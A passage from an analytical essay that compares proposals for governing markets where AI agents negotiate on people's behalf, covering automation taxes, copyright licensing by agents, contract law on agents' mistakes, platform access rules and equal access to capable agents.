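Krier raises Acemoglu's problem himself and replies that public records of agents' deals would make it harder for officials to steal, and that software could audit public spending and look for corruption. These measures would help voters and courts that already have the power to act on an audit, but would do little against a ruler who controls the courts.

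Krier also expects the state to become "a lot leaner", but the cluster suggests it would still have plenty to do, because someone must decide who holds the right to the peak hour, whether a fine is a price or a deterrent, which jobs are real enough to deserve compensation, and whether sellers may match each other's prices. Prices also don't reveal everything people know. For example, a taxi's agent has a reason to understate what the trip is worth.

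*Virtual Agent Economies* focuses more on what happens when such markets fail. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse often blamed on automated trading. Agents could cause a similar crash before anyone could react, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues want designers to choose a market's permeability, meaning how easily the market and the human economy can affect each other.

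On the cluster, agents could pay each other in credits that buy only computing time. If a bug made A's agent bid everything it had, A's company would lose its credits but not its money. But the companies would miss some worthwhile deals, because B's company could not use spare cash to buy a quiet hour and A's company could not spend its earnings elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless and expect the right degree of separation to differ between sectors.

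No company alone can control how permeable the boundary is between agents' markets and the human economy. If one operator limits its agents to credits, customers may move to a cluster that accepts money, even if a crash there could hurt everyone. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think only coordination can keep agents' markets separate from the human economy.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas start from a harm that they think voluntary agreements can't contain, the sales that companies cost each other by replacing workers with AI. They would charge each company for the loss that falls on its rivals, through a tax on each automated task of

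ℓ(1 − 1/N),

where N is the number of companies and ℓ is the spending the industry loses per task. In the earlier example with ten companies, the tax is 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 of a wage, and it brings automation down to the best level for the group.

The tax can work where a contract fails because companies cannot opt out of it. A tax authority can also demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals never see. The authority doesn't need to know the exact rate, because the loss grows with the square of the excess automation. A tax at half the right rate would still remove three-quarters of the loss. A tax on profits would not change automation, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the company chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

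The companies' support for the tax would depend on where the money went. If the government returned it to them in equal shares, each company would gain as much as under an agreement that all ten kept. If the government kept the money, each would be worse off than with no automation, by an amount equal to 4.9% of its original wage bill. Companies might therefore back the tax in return for a promise of refunds, but Acemoglu argues that a state cannot bind itself to keep such promises. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas lean towards spending the money on displaced workers, especially on retraining.

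Their case for a tax also depends on those workers earning less afterwards. If most of them found better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending, and the model would imply a subsidy instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

### A test case in copyright

Jurcys and Fenwick apply these questions to writers whose work AI companies use. By April 2026, copyright holders and AI companies had signed about 280 licences, but individual writers received little of the money. In their example, a novelist's agent answers every request for her work. It might allow non-commercial text mining for free and charge $0.10 for commercial use of a novel.

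This scheme can work without copyright reform, as they say, only if the law already gives Alice something to sell. If courts decide that training on published books is fair use, which requires no permission, a developer with a lawful copy can ignore her agent. She could then sell only what the developer can't get elsewhere, such as unpublished work.

A class action against Anthropic shows how much writers' pay depends on their legal rights. In 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for about $3,000 per work, usually to be split equally between author and publisher. That figure reflects the legal risk from piracy, so it is a poor guide to what a developer would pay for permission to train. Jurcys and Fenwick concede that a single work often adds almost nothing to a large training set, which suggests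 that many writers would earn very little even with a clear right over training.

Agents could also miss good deals for trivial reasons. If Alice's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the buyer's agent leaves after two, they will never agree. If Alice has a co-author, one author's agent may grant permission while the other's refuses it.

Jurcys and Fenwick propose three layers of supervision: existing law as the base, technical standards for how agents negotiate, and institutions that monitor the whole market, for example by auditing large operators' pricing programs. They would also require minimum conditions for bargaining, including logs that auditors can read, some explanation of offers, and access to typical licence terms.

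They also suggest protections similar to a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles one party to the best terms the other side gives anyone. This could protect writers with weak agents, but a developer that must extend every concession to all writers has a strong reason not to make any.

### What contract law already settles

When A's agent and B's agent agree on a price of 80, most American states already treat the deal as a contract between the two companies. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that 49 states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Ordinary contract law still governs what those terms mean.

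An agent's mistakes are harder to handle. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed them in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country adopts it. The Model Law generally attributes an automated system's actions to the party that uses it. However, one party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the first party knew or should have known that the other could not reasonably have expected that action.

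Suppose the peak hour is worth 140 to A tonight, but A's agent doesn't know this and accepts 80. B had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the deal stands. If A's agent misplaces a decimal point and accepts 0.80, B should have realised something was wrong, and probably can't hold A to the price. If A's agent is a poor negotiator and accepts 61, the deal also stands.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs bought ether from a company called B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and the court ruled for B2C2. Because the programs followed fixed instructions, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote its program, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. That test would be hard to apply to a language model,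 because the people who build it don't decide what price it will offer in a given negotiation.

Companies have to answer for the information their software gives customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. But a company whose own agent negotiates a bad price may have little claim against the agent's developer. The European Union's new rules on defective products, which apply to software sold after 9 December 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The company would therefore have to rely mainly on its contract with the developer.

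### Rules that companies write

A platform can stop an agent from bargaining by denying it access. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) describes how American platforms do this through their terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a computer-crime law. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points towards requiring an agent to have the platform's permission as well as its user's. If that becomes the rule, the cluster's operator could ban outside agents and make both companies use its own.

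Pattison and colleagues propose the opposite presumption, that an agent should normally be able to use any service that the person it acts for may use, just as people can choose their own web browser. Platforms would have to publish their policies on agents and could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means. Agents would have to identify themselves, but where a person could visit anonymously, an agent could prove that somebody had authorised it without revealing who.

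The platforms' strongest argument is the cost of serving agents. Pattison and colleagues say they have been told that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. They accept server load as a legitimate reason to limit agents, but not a platform's desire to protect its own agent from competition. They also suggest that lost advertising revenue may not justify limits, although they offer no complete plan for replacing it. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, which Pattison and colleagues describe as very close to their work.

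This dispute matters for Krier's proposal. He expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly, which would force developers to make loyal ones. But users can't switch to a better agent if the platform blocks it. They also have to notice the problem, and people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't.

Developers also make rules when they train agents to negotiate in a certain way. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while remaining fair to the other side. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as being loyal to a client without disregarding the other party. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). One of the unnamed people said that Anthropic was also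 studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

Lawyers are an imperfect analogy for this, because a law firm normally can't represent both sides of a dispute, while one developer's model could easily run both A and B. If the developer trained that model to aim for an even split, A would get 80 where it might otherwise have settled for 65. The developer would move 15 a night from B's company to A's without owning the cluster or holding public office.

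A single developer may also find it difficult to maintain fair norms alone. 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better in Project Swap. If that advantage holds in commercial markets, customers who want the best price will choose the developer with the least considerate agents. A common standard would remove this pressure, but the developers or a government would first have to agree on it.

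### Who gets a good agent

Michelle Vaccaro, who studied the 180,000 negotiations described earlier, thinks capable agents could give skilled representation to people who have no time to learn negotiation and can't afford to hire someone, 凤凰网 reports. But if the richest people and companies use the best agents, their advantages could grow, widening inequality. In Project Swap, Anthropic found that the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did, so careful instructions may not make up for a weak model.

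*Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an AI agent as a matter of justice. It treats agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something useful whatever a person wants from life. Everyone would need an effective agent, although some people could have better ones. Governments could provide agents directly or subsidise private services.

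Krier compares publicly funded agents to public defenders. He also suggests vouchers, like Sweden's school vouchers, that would pay for agents in matters such as legal representation and health care but not in disputes over garage parking. Officials would then have to decide which matters were essential, so he considers giving everyone a basic allowance of computing credits to spend as they wish.

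Vouchers let people choose their own agent, but those who can't tell a good agent from a bad one may choose badly, so the government would also have to publish reliable tests. If the government provides the agent itself, people may not trust it in a dispute with the government over taxes or benefits. A basic agent may also be less useful in bargaining than in tasks like writing letters, where it helps even if a neighbour has a better one. When two agents divide a surplus, each side's share depends on how good the other agent is.

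Even a good agent can't help much if its principal has too little money to bargain with, like the hospital that could not afford a quiet hour. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore discusses giving every user the same budget of a special currency, an idea based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

Suppose agents A and B each receive 100 credits that they can spend only on the peak hour and a fast overnight connection. On a common scale, A's user values the hour at 30 and the connection at 70, while B's user values them at 80 and 20. If each item costs 100 credits, A buys the connection and B buys the hour. Neither would want to swap, so the allocation passes what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's bundle to their own.

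Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents may still bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need other protection. Equal budgets also suit citizens who share a public resource better than they suit companies. If B's hospital serves a million patients and A's company has three customers, fairness does not seem to require giving them the same number of credits.

### Where the positions part

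Krier, Tomašev and colleagues, and Jurcys and Fenwick all want law to set limits on agents' markets rather than leave everything to private bargaining. Krier would even tax residents who name very high prices for their consent, so he also accepts compulsion when people can block a deal too easily.

Krier disagrees most with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas over harms that spread across many parties. Krier expects agents to bring those parties into an agreement once negotiation is easy enough, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect companies to break the agreement or stay out of it. Which view is right can depend on the harm. If A's noise disturbs B, B can get a quiet hour only by paying A or by holding the right to quiet. But a company can profit from its competitors' restraint without joining them, so the argument for a tax is much stronger there.

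Krier disagrees with Tomašev and colleagues mainly about how much harm mistakes would do. Krier trusts markets to expose bad arrangements and replace them. That is reasonable on the cluster, where a bad rule for the peak hour costs the two companies 40 a night and the operator can change it the next day. It is riskier for agents that trade financial assets, because a failure could spread to other markets before anyone changed the rule.

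Krier worries about planners who lack local knowledge, while Pattison and colleagues worry about platforms that protect their own business. A company can escape an operator's bad rules by moving to another cluster, but only if it can see the rules, take its agent with it and find a cluster that will admit it. Escaping a national law is harder. This is a reason to let operators experiment with scheduling and prices while the state protects customers' ability to leave, by requiring operators to disclose their rules and preventing them from excluding rival agents without good cause.
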